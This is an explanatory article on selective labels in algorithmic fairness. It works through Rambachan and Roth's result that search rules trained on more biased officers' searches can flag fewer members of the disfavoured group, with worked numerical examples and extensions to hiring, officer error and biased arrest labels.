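# Do automated search rules flag fewer members of a group when the human searchers behind their data were more biased against it, and how can an audit tell?

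## How search records become training data

An automated search rule selects people for officials to check. For each pedestrian, traveller, taxpayer or benefit claimant, it predicts how likely a check is to find a violation, and it flags everyone whose predicted risk reaches a set threshold. The predictions come from a statistical model trained on the results of earlier checks, and the agency has results only for the people officials chose to check. If those officials were harder on one group than on others, the data reflect that, but it is less obvious whether this makes the rule flag more of the group or fewer.

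Police searches for contraband are the main example here, as they usually are in this literature. The same situation arises wherever an agency learns the truth about a person only by acting on that person.

### From a stop to a label

From 2008 to 2013, New York City police recorded over 4 million stops under Stop, Question and Frisk, a program that let officers stop, question and search people on the street. They searched someone in over 350,000 of those stops, or roughly one in eleven, according to the counts of the public data in Rambachan and Roth's *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020).

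For each stop, the police logged the person's age, gender and build, and the time and place. X stands for recorded features like these. The police also logged race, coded here as R = 1 for members of the disfavoured group, the group officers may be biased against, and R = 0 for everyone else.

The officer on the street sees more than this. The man may turn away when the patrol car slows, or keep one hand in his jacket. The unrecorded information, U, is whatever the officer sees and uses that the data do not contain. Which information counts as X and which as U depends on the dataset. New York's officers could tick a reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object. Rambachan and Roth treat those ticks as U in their simulation because another agency's files might well lack them.

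The officer uses X, U and R to judge the man's risk and decide whether to search him. S = 1 means a search and S = 0 means none. After a search, Y = 1 if the officer found contraband and Y = 0 if not. Without a search, nobody learns whether the man had any.

A person who was never searched was still either carrying contraband or not. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes this situation, in which everyone has an outcome but some outcomes stay hidden, from one in which the outcome exists only if the decision-maker acts. For example, a loan that no bank made has no repayment record, even in principle. Contraband is the simpler case because it makes sense to ask what fraction of unsearched people were carrying it.

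Selective labels are outcomes that an agency records only for people on whom a decision-maker chose to act. In machine learning, a label is the outcome a model learns to predict. The term "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. The labelled cases are therefore not a random sample of all cases. The problem extends well beyond criminal justice, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, and it is worst where the earlier decision screened people in or out.

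D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted a model to help with small loans. Where the model was stricter than the human loan officers, he could check it, because they had made the loan and the borrower had repaid or defaulted. Where the model would have lent and the loan officers had refused, there was no repayment record to check. Search records likewise lack outcomes for people whom the rule flags but the searching officers let go. A rule that only removed some of the officers' searches would be fairly easy to evaluate from their records, but a rule that sends them to new people is not.

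### From labels to a rule

*Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between two algorithms, the "trainer" and the "screener". The trainer takes past data and produces a formula. The screener is that formula, and it scores each new person. Officers' habits enter through the data the trainer receives, and the screener then scores people those officers never met.

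In the basic set-up the trainer uses only the searched sample, the people with S = 1, since they alone have a known Y. What it estimates is

E[Y | X, R, S = 1]

which reads: among searched people of group R with recorded features X, the fraction who had contraband. (E stands for an average, and the average of a variable that is always 0 or 1 is a fraction.) The automated search rule flags a person when this number is at least c_min, a threshold that the agency picks.

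The agency would like to know E[Y | X, R], the same fraction among everyone with those features, searched or not. The two fractions can differ widely. In an invented example, officers stop 1,000 men in their twenties, late at night, in one precinct. They search the 100 who look most suspicious and find contraband on 30, so the model predicts a rate of 30% for such men. If 45 of the 900 men who weren't searched also had contraband, the true rate is 75 in 1,000, or 7.5%. With c_min at 20%, the rule flags all such men based on a rate that holds only for the 100 who were searched.

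The gap comes from U. If officers had picked those 100 men at random, the searched men would have resembled the rest, and 30% would have been a fair estimate for all of them. The corresponding assumption, which statisticians call missing at random, is that among people with the same recorded features and group, whether someone was searched is unrelated to the outcome. Much of the technical work on selective labels depends on whether this assumption is made. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) is typical. It derives only partial answers when the decision-maker may have seen more than the algorithm does, and gets exact ones by assuming that labels are missing at random and that every kind of person had some chance of selection.

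### What it means for an officer to be biased

"Bias" needs a definition before anyone can ask what more of it does. Rambachan and Roth use one from economics. Count a find as worth 1 to the officer, and let each search cost c in time and trouble. An officer who cares about nothing else searches whenever the chance of a find is at least c. If a find is worth five times the cost of a search, c is 0.20 and the officer searches anyone whose risk is 20% or more. Now add a bonus τ that the officer gets from searching a member of the disfavoured group, whatever the search turns up. The payoff from a search becomes Y + τR − c, and the officer searches when

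E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR.

The bias parameter τ is the amount by which the officer lowers the search threshold for one group. With c = 0.20 and τ = 0.05, the officer searches members of the disfavoured group if their risk of carrying contraband is at least 15%, and everyone else if it is at least 20%. The officer would search a man with a 17% risk if he belonged to the disfavoured group (R = 1), but not otherwise (R = 0).

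Economists call this taste-based discrimination, after Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). The decision-maker acts as if he had a taste for treating one group worse and gives something up to do so. Becker's employer loses profit by turning away good applicants, and the biased officer spends time on searches that are not worth making.

In statistical discrimination, the decision-maker holds everyone to the same threshold but uses group membership as evidence about risk. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a car insurer that charges men more because men have more accidents. An officer with τ = 0 can still discriminate this way, because the risk estimate on the left of the formula includes R. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) notes that better information about the individual could shrink or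 remove statistical discrimination. That information would not change an officer's taste for discrimination.

An officer may also apply one threshold to everyone but wrongly believe that members of one group are riskier than they are. An officer who overestimates the risk of every member of the group by five percentage points makes exactly the same searches as one whose taste for discrimination is τ = 0.05, so search records cannot be used to distinguish them. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that Becker counted such ignorance as taste-based discrimination, and Rambachan and Roth likewise let τ stand for preferences, costs or misperceptions. But τ cannot represent error that varies from person to person within the group, as a stereotype might produce. Rambachan and Roth say that other models of discrimination, including those based on stereotypes, may lead to different conclusions from theirs.

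### Measures of fairness

Suppose a rule has judged 1,000 members of one group, and suppose, as no agency ever could, that someone knows what each of them was carrying. Every person falls into one of four cells. (The figures are again invented.)

| | Contraband (Y = 1) | No contraband (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 true positives | 140 false positives |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives | 760 true negatives |

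Fairness metrics compare numbers like these between groups. The definitions below follow Corbett-Davies and Goel and the textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, but use the terms of a search.

- Flagged share: the fraction of the group that the rule selects for search, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. When it is equal across groups, the rule satisfies demographic parity.
- Precision: the fraction of flagged people who have contraband, here 60 of 200, or 30%.
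- True positive rate: the fraction of people with contraband whom the rule flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%.
- False positive rate: the fraction of people without contraband whom the rule flags, here 140 of 900, or about 16%.
- Calibration: among members of the group to whom the model gives a risk of, say, 30%, contraband turns up on 30%. This one depends on the scores themselves, so the four cells are not enough to work it out.

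The hit rate, the fraction of an officer's searches that find contraband, is the human counterpart of a rule's precision. "Positive" here means only that the rule flags a person for a search, so a false positive is a flagged person who has no contraband. In hiring or lending, by contrast, a false positive benefits the person selected.

The flagged share is the only measure in the list that doesn't depend on the outcome Y, so an agency can compute it for everyone by running the rule and counting the people it flags. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* makes this point about demographic parity in general. To state any of the other measures as a full-population metric, one that covers everyone the rule will judge, an auditor needs outcomes for people whom nobody searched.

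### The common expectation and a result against it

Most people who have thought about biased records expect them to produce biased rules. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) is the best-known legal statement of this worry. It says that imperfect data can let algorithms "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a Council of Europe study, draws on that article to describe two ways this can happen through training data. One is biased labels. In the 1980s, a British medical school used its past admission decisions to train a program that sorted applications, and the program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, much as the staff had. The other is a biased sample. If the police have stopped more people from one ethnic group, their files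 will over-represent that group, and a model trained on those files may rate its members as more likely to commit crimes.

The title of *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019), a law review article on risk assessment in criminal justice, adapts the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". Mayson compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past, because if black people were arrested more often than white people in the old data, an accurate model will predict more arrests of black people.

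Rambachan and Roth reach the opposite conclusion for a rule trained on the searched sample to predict Y. Their model shows an effect they call bias reversal, in which the rule flags fewer members of a group the more biased the officers were against it.

The papers disagree about less than their titles suggest. Mayson writes about the event that the model predicts. Arrest is a poor stand-in for crime, and if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, arrests overstate that group's share of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias. Rambachan and Roth assume there is none. In their model a search reveals the truth, no officer plants or overlooks evidence, and bias affects only who gets searched. The medical school doesn't contradict their model, since its program learned to predict the staff's decisions and had no measure of how good a doctor anyone became. The two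 sides do disagree about the biased sample. The common view is that over-searching a group makes it look worse, while Rambachan and Roth's model implies that it makes the group look better.

Even if they are right about that, their theorem concerns how the flagged share changes as τ rises. They take no position on whether the rule is fair at any given τ. They claim only that if a rule built on biased officers' searches is unfair to the group, one built on unbiased officers' searches is at least as unfair, because it flags at least as many of the group's members and treats everyone else the same.

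Suppose a rule would flag 40% of the disfavoured group if it were trained on searches by unbiased officers, but flags 30% when trained on the city's actual searches. Bias has lowered the flagged share, as the theorem predicts. Judging whether 30% is the right share requires a standard from outside the theorem. Corbett-Davies and Goel favour applying the same threshold to the most accurate estimate of each person's risk. If that would flag 15% of the group, then by that standard the rule still flags twice as many of its members as it should.

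## Why more biased searching can lower the flagged share

When an officer searches only the people who look most suspicious, the search records cover unusually risky people. If the officer instead searches nearly every member of a group, the records resemble the whole group, and contraband turns up in a smaller share of searches. A model trained on these broader records therefore predicts a lower risk for that group. This mechanism explains Rambachan and Roth's result.

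The effect requires selective labels, taste-based bias and unrecorded information U that is relevant to risk.

### The proof

Take all the members of one group who share the same recorded features, and call them a type. The true risk of a type is E[Y | X, R], the fraction of all its members who carry contraband. Individuals within the type differ in ways that the officer can see and the data omit. Each person's hidden excess risk, D, measures this difference:

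D = E[Y | X, U, R] − E[Y | X, R].

A man who turns away from the patrol car may have a D of +0.20, meaning his risk is 20 percentage points above the average for his type. Someone who looks unusually relaxed has a negative D. D averages zero across the type.

The officer searches when E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR. Subtracting the type's true risk from both sides gives

D ≥ c − τR − E[Y | X, R].

The right-hand side, which we call the bar T, is the same for everyone of a given type. The officer therefore searches exactly those people of that type whose hidden excess risk is at least T.

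The model learns E[Y | X, R, S = 1], the fraction of searched people of that type who had contraband. Rambachan and Roth assume that the officer judges each person's risk correctly, so this fraction equals the average risk of the people searched. Each person's risk is the type's true risk plus D. The prediction is therefore

E[Y | X, R, S = 1] = E[Y | X, R] + E[D | X, R, D ≥ T],

or, in words, the type's true risk plus the average hidden excess risk among those searched. The second term can't be negative, because cutting off the lower end of a set of numbers never lowers its average. The model either gets a type's risk right or overestimates it.

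If the officer becomes more biased, the first term stays the same, because τ affects whom the officer searches and not what people carry. (Rambachan and Roth assume that nobody stops carrying contraband because searches have become more likely. Some earlier economic models of police searches do allow for that response.) The second term can change for the disfavoured group. A higher τ lowers the bar for that group, so the officer starts to search people whose D lies below the old bar. Everyone the officer was already searching had a D at or above the old bar, so adding these people lowers the average. If nobody lies between the two bars, the average stays the same. For everyone else R = 0, so τR is zero and the bar doesn't move.

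That proves Theorem 1: as τ rises, the predicted risk of every type in the disfavoured group falls or stays the same, while the predictions for everyone else don't change. When τ reaches c, the officer searches every member of the disfavoured group, so the average D is zero and the predictions for that group equal the true risks.

Without U, labels would be missing at random, so the formula would give D = 0 for everyone, and the officers' bias would not affect the predictions.

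Corollary 1 shows that as τ rises, the flagged share of the disfavoured group falls or stays the same, and the flagged share of everyone else doesn't change. The automated rule flags a type when its prediction reaches c_min, and predictions for the disfavoured group only fall as τ rises. So if the rule flags someone in that group after training on more biased searches, it would also have flagged them after training on less biased ones.

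Both results assume that the model has learned E[Y | X, R, S = 1] exactly, as if from unlimited data, and does not correct for how officers chose whom to search. With limited records, chance errors could make the estimate for a particular type too high or too low.

### A worked example

Suppose that the recorded features distinguish only two types of people, A and B, and that half the disfavoured group belongs to each. Type A contains equal numbers of people with true risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so its average true risk is 0.30. Type B contains equal numbers of people with true risks of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so its average is 0.40. The officer can tell people within each type apart, but the data show only "A" or "B".

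Let the search cost c be 0.45 and the agency's threshold c_min be 0.42. An unbiased officer searches only people whose risk is at least 0.45. In type A, those people all have a risk of 0.5, so the model predicts 0.50 for all of type A. In type B, they have risks of 0.5 and 0.6, so the model predicts 0.55. With τ = 0.2, the officer's threshold drops to 0.25. The officer now searches members of type A with risks of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the prediction for type A falls to 0.40.

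| Bias τ | Officer's threshold | Share of the group the officer searches | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Share of the group the rule flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0% |

As bias grows, the officer searches more of the group, and the rule trained on those searches flags less of it. The flagged share moves in steps because it changes only when a type's prediction crosses c_min. For example, raising τ from 0 to 0.1 lowers both predictions but doesn't change any decisions.

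Now suppose white people, who are not in the disfavoured group, have the same two types with the same risks. Their predictions stay at 0.50 and 0.55 in every row, and the rule flags all of them.

In the first row of the table, the rule flags everybody even though the officer has no bias. The agency asked for searches with at least a 42% chance of finding contraband. The model's predictions average 52.5%, but searching the whole group would find contraband only 35% of the time. A rule based on the true risks of the two types would flag nobody, since both are below 42%.

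This doesn't depend on the example's numbers. An unbiased officer searches only people whose risk is at least c, so the average risk of the people searched is at least c for every type. Any agency that sets c_min at or below c therefore flags every type for which it has search records. By the same reasoning, predictions for the disfavoured group are at least c − τ, so the rule can leave members of that group unflagged only if the officers' threshold for it, c − τ, is below c_min. In the example, that requires a τ above 0.03. The effect of a given amount of bias on the flagged share depends on c_min. If c_min were 0.25, the rule would flag the whole group in all four rows.

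Corollary 1 also relies on an assumption, which Rambachan and Roth state in a footnote, that officers search at least some people of every type. Otherwise the model has no outcomes to learn from for some types. If the example also includes a type C, with risks of 0.04, 0.14, 0.24, 0.34 and 0.44, an unbiased officer searches none of these people, and an agency might reasonably decide not to flag a type that has never been searched. At τ = 0.1 the officer begins to search the people with a risk of 0.44, so the model predicts 0.44 for all of type C and the rule flags all of them. More bias has then raised the flagged share because it brought type C into the data for the first time. At τ = 0.2 the prediction drops to 0.39 and the rule stops flagging type C. An agency with many recorded features and few searches could have many types like C, and whether they are flagged depends on how its software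 handles types with no search outcomes.

### Better predictions are not the same as fair treatment

In the example, predictions for the disfavoured group become more accurate as the officers become more biased. The error for type A shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15, then 0.10, then zero. The officers' excess searches make the data on the group more representative, though its members bear the burden of being searched. White people don't undergo these extra searches, and the model continues to overestimate their risk by as much as before.

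So at τ = 0.4 the rule flags none of the disfavoured group and all of the white people, although the two groups are identical. If the agency knew each type's true risk, it would flag nobody in either group, so the rule's wrong decisions are all about white people. Someone who compared only the two flagged shares might conclude that the rule flags too few of the disfavoured group and raise that group's scores, which would make both sets of predictions wrong.

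The theorem concerns only what happens as τ rises, so the group that officers are biased against can still be flagged more than the other. Suppose the disfavoured members of type A had risks of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, while the white members kept the original five. The average is 0.30 for both. But officers with τ = 0.1 would search only the people at 0.5 and 0.6 in the disfavoured group, and the model would predict 0.55 for that group against 0.50 for white people of the same type. With c_min at 0.52, the rule would flag the disfavoured members of type A but not the white ones. Bias reversal still holds here, since the disfavoured group's prediction drops to about 0.47 at τ = 0.2. At τ = 0.1, though, the officers' bias hasn't yet lowered that prediction, and the wider spread of hidden risks has raised it.

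To test the theorem, an auditor therefore has to compare rules trained on more and less biased searches of the same population. Finding that the disfavoured group has a higher or lower flagged share isn't enough to show whether the theorem holds.

### When the agency has a fixed number of searches

Corollary 1 assumes that the agency uses a fixed threshold and can carry out as many searches as that threshold implies. Many agencies can't, because they have a set number of inspectors or a set budget. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), a study of tax audits by the US Internal Revenue Service, models audit selection with a budget of $125 million, the average estimated total cost of audits from 2010 to 2014. It ranks taxpayers by the predicted return on the money spent auditing them, so whether the agency audits a particular taxpayer depends on how everyone else scores.

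A limit of this kind changes how officers' bias affects the other group. The example with the original risks illustrates this if there are equal numbers of white people and members of the disfavoured group, and the agency searches the half of the population with the highest predictions.

| Bias τ | Disfavoured group flagged, fixed threshold | White people flagged, fixed threshold | Disfavoured group flagged, fixed number | White people flagged, fixed number |
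|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At τ = 0, the rule picks type B from both groups. At τ = 0.1, type B in the disfavoured group and type A among white people both score 0.50. The table is for an agency that breaks this tie at random. At τ = 0.2, every white person scores higher than every member of the disfavoured group.

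The share of white people flagged stays the same if the rule uses a fixed threshold. But if the rule flags a fixed number of people, every search no longer assigned to the disfavoured group goes to somebody else. White people's flagged share then doubles, even though officers treated them no differently and their own records haven't changed. Rambachan and Roth's theorem applies to a fixed threshold, but their simulation on New York stops looks at the top half of people by predicted risk, which is a fixed number.

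When the number of searches is fixed, improving the predictions for one group can also make the agency's choices worse. When officers are unbiased, the model overestimates risk by the same amounts in both groups, so its scores are too high but its ranking is right. The agency searches everyone in type B and finds contraband 40% of the time. At τ = 0.2, the scores for the disfavoured group are closer to the truth, but the scores for white people are as inflated as before. The agency now searches white members of type A, whose true risk is 0.30, ahead of members of the disfavoured group in type B, whose true risk is 0.40. Its hit rate falls to 35%, because the ranking is reliable only if the errors for the two groups are about equal.

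### Hiring and lending

Bias produces more labels for the disfavoured group in searches but fewer in hiring. A manager who is biased against a group demands more of its applicants, hires fewer of them, and learns only how well those few perform. Similarly, a loan officer who lends only to the safest borrowers from one neighbourhood sees nearly all of them repay.

Rambachan and Roth handle this by turning the bias around. Let Y now stand for a successful hire and S = 1 for a decision to hire. The manager hires when

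E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τ′R,

where τ′ is the extra amount that the manager demands from the disfavoured group. This is the search model with τ = −τ′, so the proof carries over with the direction reversed. As τ′ rises, the bar rises, the few who clear it have more and more going for them that the data don't record, and the model's prediction for the group goes up. Their Corollary 3 says that a hiring rule with a fixed threshold then hires at least as many members of the group as before. Being selected is now a benefit, so the rule again becomes more favourable to the group as the human becomes more biased against it.

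Suppose the risks for types A and B in the search example are instead chances of doing the job well, and an unbiased manager hires anyone whose chance is at least 0.25. From this manager's data, the model predicts 0.40 for A and 0.45 for B. A manager with τ′ = 0.1 requires a chance of at least 0.35, and the predictions rise to 0.45 and 0.50. With τ′ = 0.2, they rise to 0.50 and 0.55. A firm that hires every type with a predicted chance of at least 0.42 would hire only type B using the unbiased manager's data, but both types using either biased manager's data.

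Unlike the search predictions, these predictions are getting worse. The true figure for type A is still 0.30, and the error grows from 0.10 to 0.15 to 0.20. Rambachan and Roth distinguish the statistical error in a prediction from how much the prediction favours a group, since both are often called "bias". More human bias gives the group lower scores and smaller errors in searches, but higher scores and larger errors in hiring. Both changes favour the group, but only the change in searches comes from the model having more information about it.

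*Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) analyzes a firm that inherits hiring records from a prejudiced manager. Each applicant sends two signals. The firm's records contain one, such as education and experience, but only the manager sees the other, such as the applicant's manner in an interview. The firm trains a model on the people who were hired and uses it to screen new applicants from the disadvantaged group. If the manager had hired everyone, the model's scores would equal the applicants' true chances of success. If the manager was so prejudiced as to hire only near-certain successes, the model would predict success for almost anyone.

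As prejudice grows, the firm's expected profit from this model falls steadily, because the inflated scores lead it to hire more people who can't do the job. Jin also finds that the firm does better with records from a manager who favoured the group than with records from an impartial one. An impartial manager who uses unrecorded information still selects, as in the first row of the search example, and the model scores the whole group as if it were like the people selected. This error is smaller when the manager hires nearly everyone, because there is less selection.

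Rambachan and Roth point out that if a decision-maker deliberately gives a group easier access, a model trained on the results may therefore treat the group less favourably. If a manager lowers the hiring bar for a group, he hires weaker applicants from it, and the model then predicts worse performance from the group's later applicants. Similarly, if an officer goes easy on a group and searches only its most suspicious members, the group's recorded hit rate will look alarmingly high.

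Jin mentions that employers may be able to recover missing labels in a way that police mostly can't. A rejected applicant may go to work for a competitor, which then learns how productive that person is. If the first firm could get that information, it would have labels for those applicants too.

### Officers who misjudge risk

So far the officer has judged everyone's risk perfectly. Real decision-makers don't, and Rambachan and Roth cite evidence that even experienced bail judges rank defendants badly. They therefore add a random error ε to the officer's judgement, so that the officer searches when

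E[Y | X, U, R] + ε ≥ c − τR.

The simple version of the proof fails when officers misjudge risk, because it relies on everyone added by a lower search bar having a lower risk than everyone already searched. With errors, a lower bar also adds high-risk people whose risk the officer had underestimated. The average risk of the people searched still falls if the chance of a search rises proportionally more for low-risk people than for high-risk people.

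Proposition 1 gives conditions that guarantee this. Among people of the same group with the same recorded features, the error must be unrelated to U and to the outcome, and its distribution must have an increasing hazard. The hazard at a given value is the density at that value divided by the probability of getting a value at least that large. In engineering, it is the rate at which machines that have lasted to a certain age break down at that age, and it increases if machines wear out (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004, *Log-concave Probability and its Applications*).

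The officer's threshold is t = c − τ. The officer searches a person with a true risk of 0.1 only if the error is at least t − 0.1, and a person with a true risk of 0.5 only if it is at least t − 0.5, so searching the low-risk person requires a larger error. When t falls slightly, each person's chance of being searched grows, and the proportional rate of growth is the hazard at the error required to search that person. If the hazard is higher at larger errors, the low-risk person's chance grows proportionally faster. The searched sample then contains a larger proportion of low-risk people, and the prediction falls.

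Suppose a type has equal numbers of people with risks of 0.1 and 0.5, and officers have a search cost of 0.60 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the officers are unbiased, they search 0.6% of the low-risk people and 31% of the high-risk people, and the model predicts 0.49. With τ = 0.2, they search 7% and 69%. The low-risk people's chance of being searched rises about elevenfold while the high-risk people's roughly doubles, so the prediction falls to 0.46. With τ = 0.5, it falls to 0.36.

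Suppose the same officers make a different kind of error. They judge a person's risk exactly right 80% of the time, overestimate it enough to search anyone 10% of the time, and underestimate it enough to let anyone go 10% of the time. The average error is still zero. Nobody's true risk reaches 0.60, the threshold without bias, so unbiased officers search only by mistake, and equally often for low-risk and high-risk people. The model correctly predicts 0.30. With τ = 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.40, and the officers search 90% of the high-risk people but still 10% of the low-risk ones. The prediction rises to 0.46. With τ = 0.5, they search 90% of both, and the prediction returns to 0.30. An agency with c_min at 0.42 would flag this type only when τ = 0.2, so a moderate amount of bias would raise the flagged share and a large amount would lower it again.

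These errors violate the hazard condition because they are either zero or enormous. Bagnoli and Bergstrom list the normal, logistic and uniform distributions among those with an increasing hazard. The exponential distribution is a borderline case because its hazard is constant. The Pareto, lognormal and Student's t distributions fail the condition, and all three produce very large values more often than a normal distribution does. So the proposition covers officers whose misjudgements are mostly modest, but not officers who are usually about right and sometimes wildly wrong. Bias reversal may still occur for the second group, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

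The proposition also holds the officers' errors fixed while τ changes. Rambachan and Roth treat errors that differ between groups as a separate form of discrimination. Officers might be worse at reading the behaviour of people from one group without wanting to search them any more than others. Their searches of that group would be closer to random, so the model would tend to overestimate the group's risk by less, and its predictions for the group would be lower for a reason unrelated to τ.

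## When more biased searching raises the flagged share instead

The proof of bias reversal assumes a model that predicts whether searched people had contraband. But an agency also has records of people officers stopped without searching. If the model learns from all the stops, more bias can raise the flagged share.

### What the model predicts

An agency that wants to use all its stops could train the model to predict S, the officer's decision to search. The model then estimates E[S | X, R], the fraction of each type that officers search. Theorem 2 in Rambachan and Roth states that this fraction rises or stays the same for the disfavoured group as τ rises. This is because a higher τ lowers the search threshold for that group, so officers still search everyone they searched before and may search more people.

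Alternatively, the agency could count everyone officers didn't search as innocent. The label is then Y·S, which is 1 only if an officer searched the person and found contraband. By Theorem 3, the prediction for the disfavoured group again rises or stays the same as τ rises, since an extra search may add a find but can't cancel one. By Corollary 2, under either label, a rule with a fixed threshold that flags someone in the group at a low τ also flags them at a higher one. This effect, called bias inheritance, also holds when officers misjudge risk, whatever form their errors take, because a lower search threshold raises everyone's chance of a search.

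For type A in the last section's example, whose true risk is 0.30, the three labels give these predictions:

| Bias τ | Label Y, searched sample | Label S, everyone stopped | Label Y·S, everyone stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The last column, the share of a type with a recorded find, is the product of the two columns before it, the share searched and the hit rate. Bias raises the share searched and lowers the hit rate, but the product still goes up.

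As officers become more biased against a group, the searched-sample prediction falls to the group's true risk, and the Y·S prediction rises to it. Both become more accurate, but the first becomes more favourable to the group and the second less favourable. So an auditor who learns that predictions for a group are accurate still doesn't know whether bias has lowered or raised them.

A given threshold means something different for each label. With c_min at 0.42, the Y·S rule flags nobody in any row, because the highest score, type B's, reaches only 0.40. With c_min at 0.20, it flags half the group at τ = 0 and all of it at τ = 0.2. Label S measures how often officers search each type, not risk, so a threshold of 0.42 flags the types they search at least 42% of the time.

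Both labels have been used in practice. The British medical school that Zuiderveen Borgesius describes trained its admissions program on label S, and Rambachan and Roth note that this choice is also common in automated hiring. The Y·S label is common in medicine. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) lists studies, on sepsis and other conditions, that count untested patients as healthy. If clinicians test a group too rarely, the data will record some of its sick members as healthy. Women, for example, get too few tests for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained this way may recommend testing them less often than men.

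Training only on tested patients could instead make the model overestimate the risk for women in general. This would happen if clinicians require stronger signs before they test a woman and the data omit some of those signs, because the tested women would then be sicker than their records show. This is an inference from Rambachan and Roth's hiring result; Chang and Wiens don't test it.

### When the data contain everything the officer used

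As the last section noted, an officer's bias doesn't affect the predictions of a model trained only on searched people if the officer sees nothing relevant that is missing from the data. Chang and Wiens assume something like this in their model of medical testing, so a predictor trained only on tested patients could recover the true risk.

If officers apply an exact threshold and have only the recorded information, all members of a type look alike to them, so they search either everyone of that type or no one. The bias parameter then determines which types have any outcomes in the data. Chang and Wiens describe the same problem in medicine, where strict rules about symptoms leave "holes" in the training data.

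Suppose the disfavoured group consists of five equally large types with true risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and officers have no further information. Let c be 0.45 and c_min be 0.25. Unbiased officers search only the riskiest type. If the agency does not flag unsearched types, its rule flags 20% of the group. Officers with τ = 0.2 search the three riskiest types. The model then predicts all three risks correctly and the rule flags 60%, so more bias raises the flagged share even though the predictions are accurate. If officers' decisions were partly random, they would search a few people of every type, and the rule would flag 60% whatever τ was.

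Most statistical models, however, extrapolate to types that were never searched. Take type C from the last section, which unbiased officers never search, and suppose types A, B and C lie along one recorded scale, such as age, with B one step above A. The unbiased officers' searches give 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B, and the model fits a straight line through them. If C lies one step below A, the line gives 0.45 for C, and a rule with c_min at 0.42 flags it. If C lies two steps below A, the line gives 0.40 and the rule doesn't flag it. At τ = 0.1, officers search the riskiest members of type C, whose risk is 0.44, and when the line is fitted to all the searches, the rule flags type C in both cases.

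So bias either leaves type C's treatment unchanged or gets it flagged, depending on where it lies on the scale. An agency can't use its own records to check the extrapolation, because it has no outcomes for type C until someone searches it.

### When a search doesn't reveal the truth

Officers might also fabricate evidence against black people or ignore evidence against white people. Rambachan and Roth mention this in a footnote but don't work out the effects. The example can give an idea of how large those effects would be.

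At τ = 0.2, 40% of the searched people in type A really have contraband. If officers also plant some on one in six of the innocent people they search, the recorded hit rate rises to 50%, the rate honest, unbiased officers would have recorded. Planting more than that makes bias raise the group's prediction instead of lowering it. Ignoring evidence lowers the other group's prediction. If officers overlook contraband on one in five of the white carriers they search, the prediction for white members of type A drops from 0.50 to 0.40, and a rule with c_min at 0.42 stops flagging them.

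Systems differ in how much falsification it takes to affect them. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarizes simulations by Brantingham in which officers misrecord crimes. Adding 10% more crimes to the records was enough to shift the model's parameters noticeably, but removing crimes had a noticeable effect only when a substantial number were removed.

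A more common kind of label bias arises when the agency cares about offending but trains the model on arrests. An arrest resembles Y·S because it requires both an offence and an officer who acts on it. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated the effect of this bias on four risk-assessment tools in use by calculating scores for people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people of the same age and sex with similar arrests. The researchers then used national surveys to estimate how many offences had led to no arrest, and added simulated offences to people's records based on those estimates. Among people with similar estimated offending, the gap was 4.5 to 11.0 percentage points.

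The second set of figures depends on applying national arrest rates to one county and on how the researchers distributed the extra offences, so the direction is more credible than the exact size. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses data on COMPAS, a widely studied risk-assessment tool, and finds a gap in recorded reoffending of 12.42% to 19.01% between otherwise similar black and white people. The article treats this as strong but not conclusive evidence of bias in arrests. Differences that the data don't record could also produce such a gap.

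Giving a model more information can make it worse when the label is biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to collect a given number of arrests there, so that person has probably offended less. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests that takes neighbourhood into account would then give that person the higher score, despite their lower risk of offending.

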